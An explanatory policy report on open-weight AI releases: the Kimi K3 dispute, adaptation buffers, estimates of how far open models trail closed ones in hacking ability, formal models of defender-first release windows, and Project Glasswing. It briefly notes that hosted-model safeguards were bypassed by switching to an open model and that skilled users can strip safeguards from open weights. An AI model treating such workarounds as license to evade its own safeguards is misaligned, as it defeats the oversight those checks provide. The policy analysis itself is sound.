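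### Kimi K3 and the debate of 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and on July 27 it published the weights. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reported that K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind one Anthropic model and two configurations of an OpenAI model. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the best proprietary models.

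American officials objected before the weights were released. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible. In early September, Sharma (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the administration was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed foreign firms, or making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Kratsios's complaint was about stolen technology, whereas NTIA had wanted to base restrictions on measured risks of misuse. These two reasons could lead to restrictions on different models.

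Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed tighter restrictions, according to AI Frontiers, including bills that would allow developers to publish only low-risk frontier models and would make it a crime even to download others. But the limits Congress has passed all work through the government's own purchasing, Sharma notes. In December 2025, for example, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

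The technology industry answered with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24 that more than 230 companies and organizations eventually signed. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, OpenAI and Google were missing from the first version but joined within about a day. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" but do not say when a restriction would no longer be premature.

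Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. AI Frontiers had accepted the possibility of required tests a year earlier, so the two disagree less about testing than about what should happen when a model fails.

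### What a ban could enforce

A government can't take back the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful, and NTIA's *Policy Approaches* records the argument that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. Foreign websites could also keep offering the files. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* lists some awkward cases for a ban: an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a startup that has improved one, and a modified version hosted in Europe.

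A ban could still affect businesses considerably. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that people who want a dangerous open model have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can regulate all of these companies. Criminals would evade some rules, as they evade gun laws, but the rules could still reduce harm. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

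A rule for cloud companies could keep K3 from many amateurs, but it would do little about a smaller model that runs on a laptop. The Atlantic Council expected laptops due in the fall of 2026 to run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. K3 is more than 20 times larger, so its users generally need to buy or rent expensive servers.

Just Security points out that export controls on American open models would require developers to check their customers' identities, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

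A ban would thus restrict law-abiding American companies the most, including those defending against attacks, and would hardly affect foreign governments. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it used a Chinese open model because the safeguards on hosted models blocked the work.

### Harm that appears after release

The main weakness of permitting first is that restrictions may come too late. NTIA warned in 2024 that people may never be able to completely remove an ability once it appears in an open model, so restrictions work best beforehand. Under its plan, officials who see a dangerous ability in a closed model can act before an open model catches up, without waiting for an attack.

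Officials would have to act quickly. Uren cites a British estimate that open models trail by four to seven months, and American estimates are six to eight. Biden's order took nine months to produce recommendations and led to no restriction. The government can move faster, as it did in June 2026 when it blocked two new Anthropic models within days of their release, but those models ran on Anthropic's servers. K3's developer published the weights only 11 days after the announcement, and Washington had no direct authority over that developer. The Chinese government does, and it was reportedly considering its own export controls, but NTIA's thresholds would not have determined its decision.

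Kapoor and colleagues' other worked example is sexual images of real people made without their consent. They find that open image models had added considerable risk. Users had fine-tuned the models to depict particular people, and many of the models could run on a phone or laptop. By early 2024, monitoring had documented the harm well, but it was generally too late to stop the models from spreading. Authorities could still pursue people who distributed specially tuned versions, and websites could remove the images, but the original weights stayed in circulation.

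A late restriction can still stop the next model, and how much that helps depends on the kind of harm. In hacking, a published model may become less dangerous with time, because its weights stay the same while software makers fix the flaws it can find. This supports Alexander's willingness to wait, if the fixes reach users. The case for waiting is weaker in biology, because people remain vulnerable to a disease until someone develops and distributes a vaccine or treatment. A model that helps make a pathogen could therefore stay dangerous for years. A ban after the first AI-assisted attack would not affect the models already in circulation, so the government would have to rely on the other response in NTIA's template, restricting the materials.

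## Helen Toner's adaptation buffers, and how long they last

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would use the lag between closed and open models to build defenses, whereas NTIA wanted officials to use it to decide whether to restrict open models. In April 2025, she argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments cannot stop dangerous abilities from spreading for long. She calls the time before they spread an adaptation buffer, and wants society to extend it slightly and prepare as much as possible while it lasts.

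### Why a fixed capability is hard to restrict

Toner agrees with advocates of tight control that better models could make it much easier to hack a power grid or build a biological weapon, that some people will try, and that today's defenses would not reliably stop them. She rejects only their conclusion that governments must keep such models out of wide circulation indefinitely.

Her reason is that each new best model costs more to train than the last, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, reaching it again gets cheaper every year. Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A rule about the largest training runs has a frontier target, and it applies to a few companies with enormous data centers however far the technology advances. A rule about models that can help a novice make smallpox has a fixed-capability target. It also applies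 to a few companies at first, but each year more people can afford to train or run such a model. Most rules against misuse have fixed-capability targets, because a model that can help make smallpox is still dangerous after a better one appears.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made much the same distinction a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), and they gave figures. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. If costs kept falling at Mosaic's rate, a capability that cost $100 million to produce would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight.

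Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would grow more intrusive and less effective.

### What Toner would do with the time

Toner sketches a range of defensive work, much of which doesn't involve AI, and notes that she is not an expert in computer security or biology. Against hacking, she suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect and helping them change their practices, building new defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological weapons, she suggests closer screening of synthetic DNA orders, vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens,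 stockpiles of protective equipment, and better outbreak detection.

Some people argue that defenders with the newest model could simply stop attackers who have an older one. Toner expects that to work in some cases and includes it in her plan, but she doesn't think it replaces the plan's other measures.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by making it end later or start earlier. It would end later if developers kept new models private for months or years before anyone published an equivalent, and Toner supports nonproliferation to that extent. It would start earlier if dangerous abilities were forecast clearly enough for people to act on the forecasts. She praises companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a biological weapon. OpenAI had recently said that its Deep Research tool was close to giving novices meaningful help with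 known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

### A plan with no end date

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They want to keep AI that could help make weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, much as governments do with enriched uranium.

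Under their plan, sellers of advanced AI chips would need a license that names the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be, and a chip could disable itself if someone moved it to an unauthorized country. AI companies would guard their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees from stealing them, but not the most capable governments. Hosted models would have safeguards against malicious use. The plan doesn't say when these measures would end.

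Hendrycks and colleagues would spread a technology widely if it helped defenders more than attackers. But they think attackers have a lasting advantage in biology and in attacks on infrastructure, because a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen and utilities are slow to fix flaws in their software. If they are right, society could still be vulnerable to these attacks when the buffer ends, however well it had used the time.

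But the difficulty of defense would not make their own plan work, because it doesn't make cheap computing any easier to control. Chip tracking can limit who trains the largest models, and Toner supports export controls for that purpose, but she considers them useless for stopping someone from running eight graphics processors in a basement.

In practice, the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can adapt. They are often at least as worried about AI takeover as about terrorists. Her argument doesn't cover takeover, and she is less confident that society could adapt to it.

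### Avoidance, defense and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to find defenses that a list like Toner's might miss. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on AI act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three.

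Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its files and sell them to a foreign government. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company could hide its employees' names and contact details, and the state could threaten prosecution. Defense makes the attempt fail. The company could train its staff, use software that flags suspicious messages, and require the few people with access to sensitive files to get a colleague's approval before opening them. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal gets in. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, and the state could make employees less likely to work for the foreign government, which may need their know-how to use the files.

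The division is useful when time is short, because defenders who can't finish the work at one step may make progress at another. A power company that can't replace its old control software can still rehearse restarting the grid, and a hospital can install backup power.

Society also has to keep adapting. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result, and they define resilience as the capacity to do this well. The cycle can be slow even when people widely understand the harm, as they did with smoking for decades before society put measures against it in place.

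### How far open models trail closed ones

The time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open model to match it is a rough measure of the buffer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates this gap from an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability, and published its estimate in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models* (2026) compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The last row of the table is a later estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

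| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January–May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models released by June 2026 | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | Data to September 1, 2026 | 4.4 |
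| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |

For its general estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the period and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. This method favors open models, because they only have to score higher in 5% of the estimates that Epoch AI made by resampling the benchmark scores. If they had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

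The true lag may be longer still. Companies don't always release their best models, and the index leaves out models with too few public scores. Open models also do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found a lag almost twice as long on private benchmarks, and its authors suspect that the gap is even larger in real work. But testers often run open models through outside hosting services to keep their questions private, and faults in those services can make the models look weaker than they are.

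AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps against a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no one defending them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

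It isn't clear whether the buffer is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its figures suggest that open models are catching up in hacking. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four, and the gap on the private benchmarks has been growing since January 2025.

All these figures describe gaps that open models have already closed. Defenders would rather know when open models will match today's best closed models, but AISI cautions that its results do not predict this. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. The technology chief of the security company Semgrep said no open model was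 close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working attack. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The length of the buffer also depends on an attacker's hardware. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialized processors, and the best open model that fits on one such processor scored 23 points below the leader on a general index. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a home computer catch up with the frontier within a year. The buffer is therefore longer against a hobbyist with a gaming computer than against a criminal group that can rent servers. But renting can be cheap. AISI estimated that one simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

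The same data allow a rough estimate of the length of the biological buffer that Toner thought had begun. OpenAI published its warning about Deep Research, which ran on an early version of o3, in February 2025. In January 2026, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than o3 on Epoch AI's index. If skill in biology kept pace with general ability, the buffer lasted about 11 months. However, the index does not test biology, and the difference between the two scores is well within the margin of error.

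### Defenses that take years

Toner gives no schedule for her defenses, but some would clearly take longer than the lags in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues report that critical infrastructure sometimes runs unpatched software for years or decades because operators cannot interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. Hackers could also burn out a power grid's transformers, which can take years to replace. Laws can be slow too. President Biden's October 2023 order included rules on screening synthetic DNA, but a year and a half later Toner still listed such screening as work to be done. Stockpiling masks requires no new technology, so its speed depends mostly on money and factory capacity.

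Suppose a water company needs two years to replace its control system, and open models trail closed ones by four months. To finish before open models have a dangerous ability, the company has to start 20 months before any closed model has it. In August 2026 Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay of that length would let the water company start only two weeks later.

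Most of the extra time for slow defenses therefore has to come from forecasting. People have a poor record of predicting when AI will cause harm, as Jack Clark conceded in his retrospective on GPT-2. Official warnings can also come late. In June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview appeared, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

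A few months is enough time for some defenses. Software makers can fix a browser that updates itself often, and companies can train staff and rehearse their recovery from an attack. But the organizations most at risk are often slow to change. The director of SaferAI, a nonprofit, said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

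### When the buffer is too short

Toner admits that her strategy might fail. A new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might find it too hard to change their security practices. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances." She still thinks society would do better to adapt in whatever time it gets than to concentrate on restricting access. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release to gain time, but warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond.

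A short delay helps more when an unfinished defense already protects some people. Security upgrades protect one organization at a time, so if a third of hospitals upgrade before an open model catches up, those hospitals are safer. A vaccine protects nobody until it is finished, so four extra months could prevent a good deal of harm from hacking but would do much less against a new pathogen, unless researchers and manufacturers had started years earlier.

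## A mathematical model of who is delayed when a model is withheld

An adaptation buffer lasts longer for some groups than for others, since a restriction can hold back volunteer maintainers without stopping a state agency. Commey's preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models this difference mathematically. It gives the conditions under which a restriction delays defenders more than the attackers it targets, and a formula for the probability that giving defenders early access protects anyone in time.

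### Actors, policies and substitutes

Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, have several ways to get a substitute for a withheld model. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no way to get one, but their numbers grow when a capable model is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers, companies and institutions that protect their own systems and know them better than any central team could.

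A laboratory has a model that could help all three groups, and it chooses one of four policies.

- **Controlled access:** the laboratory hosts the model or limits it to approved users, and does not plan to publish the weights.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model at once, and the laboratory publishes the weights, with safeguards, after a set time.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
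- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the laboratory publishes them immediately with few safeguards.

Commey scores a policy by adding up its benefits over time, then subtracting the harm and a one-time loss for anything irreversible. Harm depends on how far attackers' capability exceeds defenders', and it grows disproportionately as that gap widens. The discount rate is 0.35 a year, so a benefit or harm one year away counts about 70% as much as the same one today.

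Commey assumes that, under restriction, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a constant rate s and distributed defenders at a constant rate d. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute after h years is e^(−sh), and their average wait is 1/s years. Commey's central values are s = 0.95 and d = 0.70 per year, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17 months.

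### How restriction can delay defenders more

Commey's first proposition compares how long each group has the capability under restriction. With a discount rate of r, adversaries have it for a fraction s/(s + r) of all discounted time, and defenders for d/(d + r). Each fraction rises with its group's rate, s or d, so adversaries have the capability for longer exactly when s is greater than d. At the central values, the fractions are 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders, so both groups lose some time with the capability, but defenders lose more.

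The next proposition gives the expected gain from immediate release at a single future date. Release adds a capability of usefulness q only for those who would not have found a substitute by then, so the expected gain for adversaries is q × e^(−sh). If the capability is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, the group that finds substitutes more slowly gains more from release. After one year at the central rates, the gain is 0.39q for adversaries and 0.50q for defenders.

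The result reverses if s is 0.2 and d is 1.5. Release then adds 0.82 to adversaries and only 0.22 to defenders, because most defenders would soon have had a substitute. Adversaries can gain more even when they would find a substitute faster than defenders. In Commey's example, s is 2 and d is 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defense, so release adds 0.68 to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders.

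Opportunistic adversaries gain the most from access to the model, since hardly any of them would have found a substitute. A restriction that fails against an intelligence agency can therefore still be worthwhile if it stops enough amateurs.

### When release overtakes control

Suppose controlled access would be the better policy if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute. As s rises, they do more harm under controlled access. They do no more harm under open release, where they have the weights from the first day anyway. The advantage of control therefore shrinks as s rises, and if it disappears, it does so at one particular rate. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey calculates that rate as

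s* = r × θ/(1 − θ)

Here θ is the advantage that control would have if s were zero, divided by the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is one half, s* is 0.35, and release is better if adversaries need less than about 2.9 years on average to get the capability. If θ is three quarters, s* is 1.05, and release is better only if they need less than about 11 months. If θ is 1 or more, which can happen if amateurs would do enough damage with open weights, there is no threshold, and control is better however fast sophisticated adversaries are. Release is better at every speed if its other benefits are large enough.

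Commey's fourth proposition is that the threshold falls as each additional defender contributes more, provided that release gives more defenders effective use of the model than control does. That condition holds easily in Commey's central case, by 0.87 to 0.12, but mostly because Commey assumed that open weights reach more than five times as many defenders as controlled access. People who download a model add to security only if they use it to fix something, and nobody has measured how many do.

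Commey also defends safeguards that users can remove. A state agency will remove them, but many amateurs won't, and the safeguards are worthwhile if the misuse they deter outweighs the trouble they cause defenders. In the central case, Commey assumes that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defense.

### The chance that a defender-first window works

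Selected defenders who receive a model early become safer only after they find the flaws, write and test the repairs, and get them installed. Let m be the rate at which they finish this work, and let the early-access window last t years. The window succeeds if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval du, u years after receiving the model, is m × e^(−mu) du. The chance that adversaries have no substitute by then is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

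P = ∫₀ᵗ m × e^(−mu) × e^(−su) du = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that one side finishes before the window closes.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (m = 0.5) | 3 months (s = 4) | 1 year | 0.11 |
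| 5 months (m = 2.5) | 13 months (s = 0.95) | 1 year | 0.70 |
| 5 months (m = 2.5) | 13 months (s = 0.95) | 4 months | 0.50 |

In the first row, a longer window would hardly help, because defenders would finish first only one time in nine even if the window never ended. Cutting the time they need from two years to three months would raise their chance to 0.50. In the last row, adversaries finish first in about 19% of cases, and in another 32% neither side has finished when the laboratory publishes the weights.

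A readiness trigger could help in those unfinished cases. If the laboratory published when either side finished, rather than after four months, the chance of success would rise from 0.50 to 0.72. The wait would average only about three and a half months, because many defenders would finish early. But the laboratory would have to know when adversaries had found a substitute, and an adversary such as a spy agency wouldn't disclose that.

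Under the fifth proposition, the best length for a window shrinks toward zero as adversaries get faster, if a head start is the window's only benefit and waiting has a downside.

### The simulations

Commey finds that the best policy at the central values is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. That is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the calculation, and Commey warns against taking it as a recommendation. To test how much the result depends on the inputs, Commey varied 13 of them together, including both substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. Commey tried 2,048 combinations spread evenly over a reference set of ranges, then repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

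| Policy | Score at central values | Best policy in reference ranges | Best policy in wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Safeguarded open weights win 43.6% of the combinations that Commey chose to test, but this isn't the probability that they are the best policy in reality, because nobody knows whether the combinations are equally likely or whether the true values lie inside the ranges. The percentages also depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Controlled access, for example, wins 7.7% of the combinations in the narrow ranges and 32.3% in the wide ones.

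The simulations are more useful for showing which facts matter most. Controlled access comes out best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. Its share changes less with how much sophisticated adversaries speed up relative to defenders, falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. The number of amateurs whom open weights would enable thus affects the choice more than the race between experts in the paper's title. As the benefits of openness increase, the share for controlled access falls from 31.5% to 6.5%, so these benefits matter about as much as opportunistic misuse.

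The window's narrow lead at the central values also depends on discounting. Publishing the weights causes the same permanent loss at any date, but Commey counts that loss as 45% smaller if publication happens 1.72 years later. This adds 0.17 to the window's score, almost four times its lead over immediate safeguarded release. If the loss counted equally at any date, immediate release would score higher than every window up to the two-year limit. A four-month window scores about −1.111 in Commey's formulas, practically the same as immediate release, despite its 50% chance of a head start. During the window, fewer defenders can use the model and the public goes without the model's other benefits, and those losses almost cancel the gain.

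### Testing the assumptions

In Commey's model, adversaries have either an adequate substitute or none, but real substitutes are often partial. An open model might find software flaws nearly as well as the withheld one but be much worse at turning them into working attacks. An analyst will overstate the case for release by counting the open model as a substitute, or the case for restriction by ignoring it. Commey suggests defining each capability separately, which helps, but a single capability can still be only partly available.

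Assuming constant rates is a more serious simplification, because it makes a substitute as likely to appear in the first month as in the tenth. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to ten months, so in practice substitutes usually take several months to appear. Suppose adversaries get a substitute exactly six months after the window opens, and defenders need five months on average. A one-year window then succeeds 71% of the time, whereas the formula gives only 55% if adversaries need six months on average.

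The formula can also overstate a window's chance of success. At m = 2.5 the average deployment takes 4.8 months, but the formula assumes some defenders finish within days. If every deployment took exactly 4.8 months, a four-month window would never succeed, although the formula gives it a 50% chance. Commey's rates are also independent, whereas a single open release can give adversaries and defenders a substitute on the same day.

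None of the inputs was measured. Commey lists six quantities that still need measuring, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from attackers whom only public release would enable. The lag of open models behind closed ones suggests that adversaries may find a substitute sooner than the assumed 13 months. If they need six months on average, a four-month window has a 43% chance of success instead of 50%. But Commey notes that the lag is an imperfect guide, because an adversary may be unable to run a very large open model, or may steal the closed one without waiting for any release.

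The model also leaves out defenses that don't use AI, such as Toner's stockpiles of protective equipment. It therefore has little relevance to biological weapons, where much of the protection would come from such measures.

Finally, Commey assumes that the laboratory publishes on the date it announced. A company can profit from postponing, but it may also publish too early because it wants to win customers from a competitor, while other people are harmed by misuse. Commey recommends tying the end of a window to completed work, such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organizations that can't deploy repairs by themselves. Somebody would still have to judge whether the work was complete.

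### Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Computer security has dealt with a similar timing problem for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw can tell the software's maker privately or announce it to everyone. An early announcement helps attackers before a patch exists, while a private report with no deadline leaves the maker little reason to hurry. In 2008 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu analyzed this choice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a public-interest body sets a protected period before it discloses the flaw, and the maker decides when to release a patch. The best period is long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to make it start promptly. The industry's usual period became 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

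Commey's window has the same structure, with an adversary finding a substitute in place of an attacker discovering the same flaw independently, and the selected defenders in place of the software's maker. But Commey leaves out the effect Arora, Telang and Xu cared about most, that a deadline can make people work faster. Commey's m stays the same however long the window is. If a firm four-month deadline cut the average deployment time from about five months to three, the chance of success would rise from 50% to 65%.

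Some evidence suggests that software makers work to a deadline. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of software flaws and passes them to the makers, gives the makers 120 days to release a fix. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, reports that in a sample of 1,417 of the initiative's advisories, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. If makers treat an AI release date the same way, a laboratory that keeps postponing that date may slow the work it is waiting for.

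The analogy is also weaker because a disclosure deadline concerns one flaw, and the danger mostly ends once users have installed the patch. A published AI model can keep finding flaws in other software, so defenders would need to be able to keep repairing them.

### A game between laboratory, defender and attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also models the timing of a release, but it follows patches and attacks step by step. A laboratory decides how many weeks before general release a defender gets a new AI model. The defender and an attacker then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users need about nine more weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Better AI makes each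 step more likely to succeed in a given week.

Giving both sides the same, better model hardly helps the defender. When both move from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's losses fall only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2. Both sides work faster, but users don't install patches any sooner, so an attacker who is ready earlier has more weeks to do damage. The defender benefits more from having a better model than the attacker, and its losses fall to 9.5 when it has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6.

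For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window is 24 weeks (168 days) when two flaws are at stake and 12 weeks when there is only one. Landolt and colleagues also varied their estimates of the models' abilities at random. Across four successive model releases, some window beat both immediate release and permanent withholding in 80% to 95% of the trials. Like Commey's percentages, these figures depend on the chosen inputs. GPT-5.1, playing five kinds of expert, produced the ability estimates, and the assumed losses from delay came from a range in which an intermediate window is best. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation therefore supports the general strategy better than it supports the 168-day figure.

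Landolt and colleagues differ from Commey mainly in assuming that the attacker can't get the new capability until the laboratory releases it. No one steals the weights or publishes a rival model, so the defender keeps its lead for the whole window. Commey's formula gives a rough idea of how much this assumption matters. At the formula's central rates, a 168-day window has a 58% chance of success, and if adversaries need six months on average to find a substitute, the chance is 49%. Landolt and colleagues also leave out the amateurs whom a public release would enable, although these amateurs heavily affect Commey's results.

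Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured part of this race in Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Mythos Preview. The firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. But the number exploited did not change, so much of that fall probably reflects the increase in disclosures.

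Mosk also found that outside researchers, who had no access, reported about half as many flaws in these firms' software and more in other firms' software. Excluded defenders can therefore still contribute by moving to code that the vetted firms are not searching, which neither formal model includes. But Mosk could not observe whether or when users installed the patches. Commey's m, the most important number in the formula, depends on installation, so it can't be estimated even from this unusually detailed record.

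## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, opened to vetted defenders first

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried giving defenders the first access to models that could find and exploit software flaws. Selected security teams got the models with few restrictions, while the public got versions that refused most hacking work, sometimes months later. Both companies kept the weights private, so they could tighten access again at any time.

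### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic accidentally revealed the model in March 2026 by publishing a draft blog post. According to Fortune (2026), the draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other AI model in hacking ability. Anthropic officially announced the model on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the same ability.

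Anthropic therefore decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to release models of that class eventually, but said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a weaker Claude Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. Anthropic also warned that defending the world's software might take years, but it did not make wider access depend on finishing that work.

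The cost of running the model was another reason for delay, though *Project Glasswing* doesn't mention it. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as calling the model very expensive to serve and promising to make it much more efficient before any general release. The prices are consistent with this. Anthropic planned to charge vetted users $125 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) once their free credits ran out. Fable 5.1, a public model from September, cost $50 per million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. But cost alone doesn't explain why Anthropic vetted its customers, since it could have sold an expensive model to anyone willing to pay.

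### Who joined Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program, launched with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. They could scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

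On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Many were in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors that had few members in the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

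Anthropic justified the expansion mainly by its forecast that many competitors would have similar models within six to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. It also said that the bottleneck for defenders had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and the roughly 200 members were at most 0.1% of that number.

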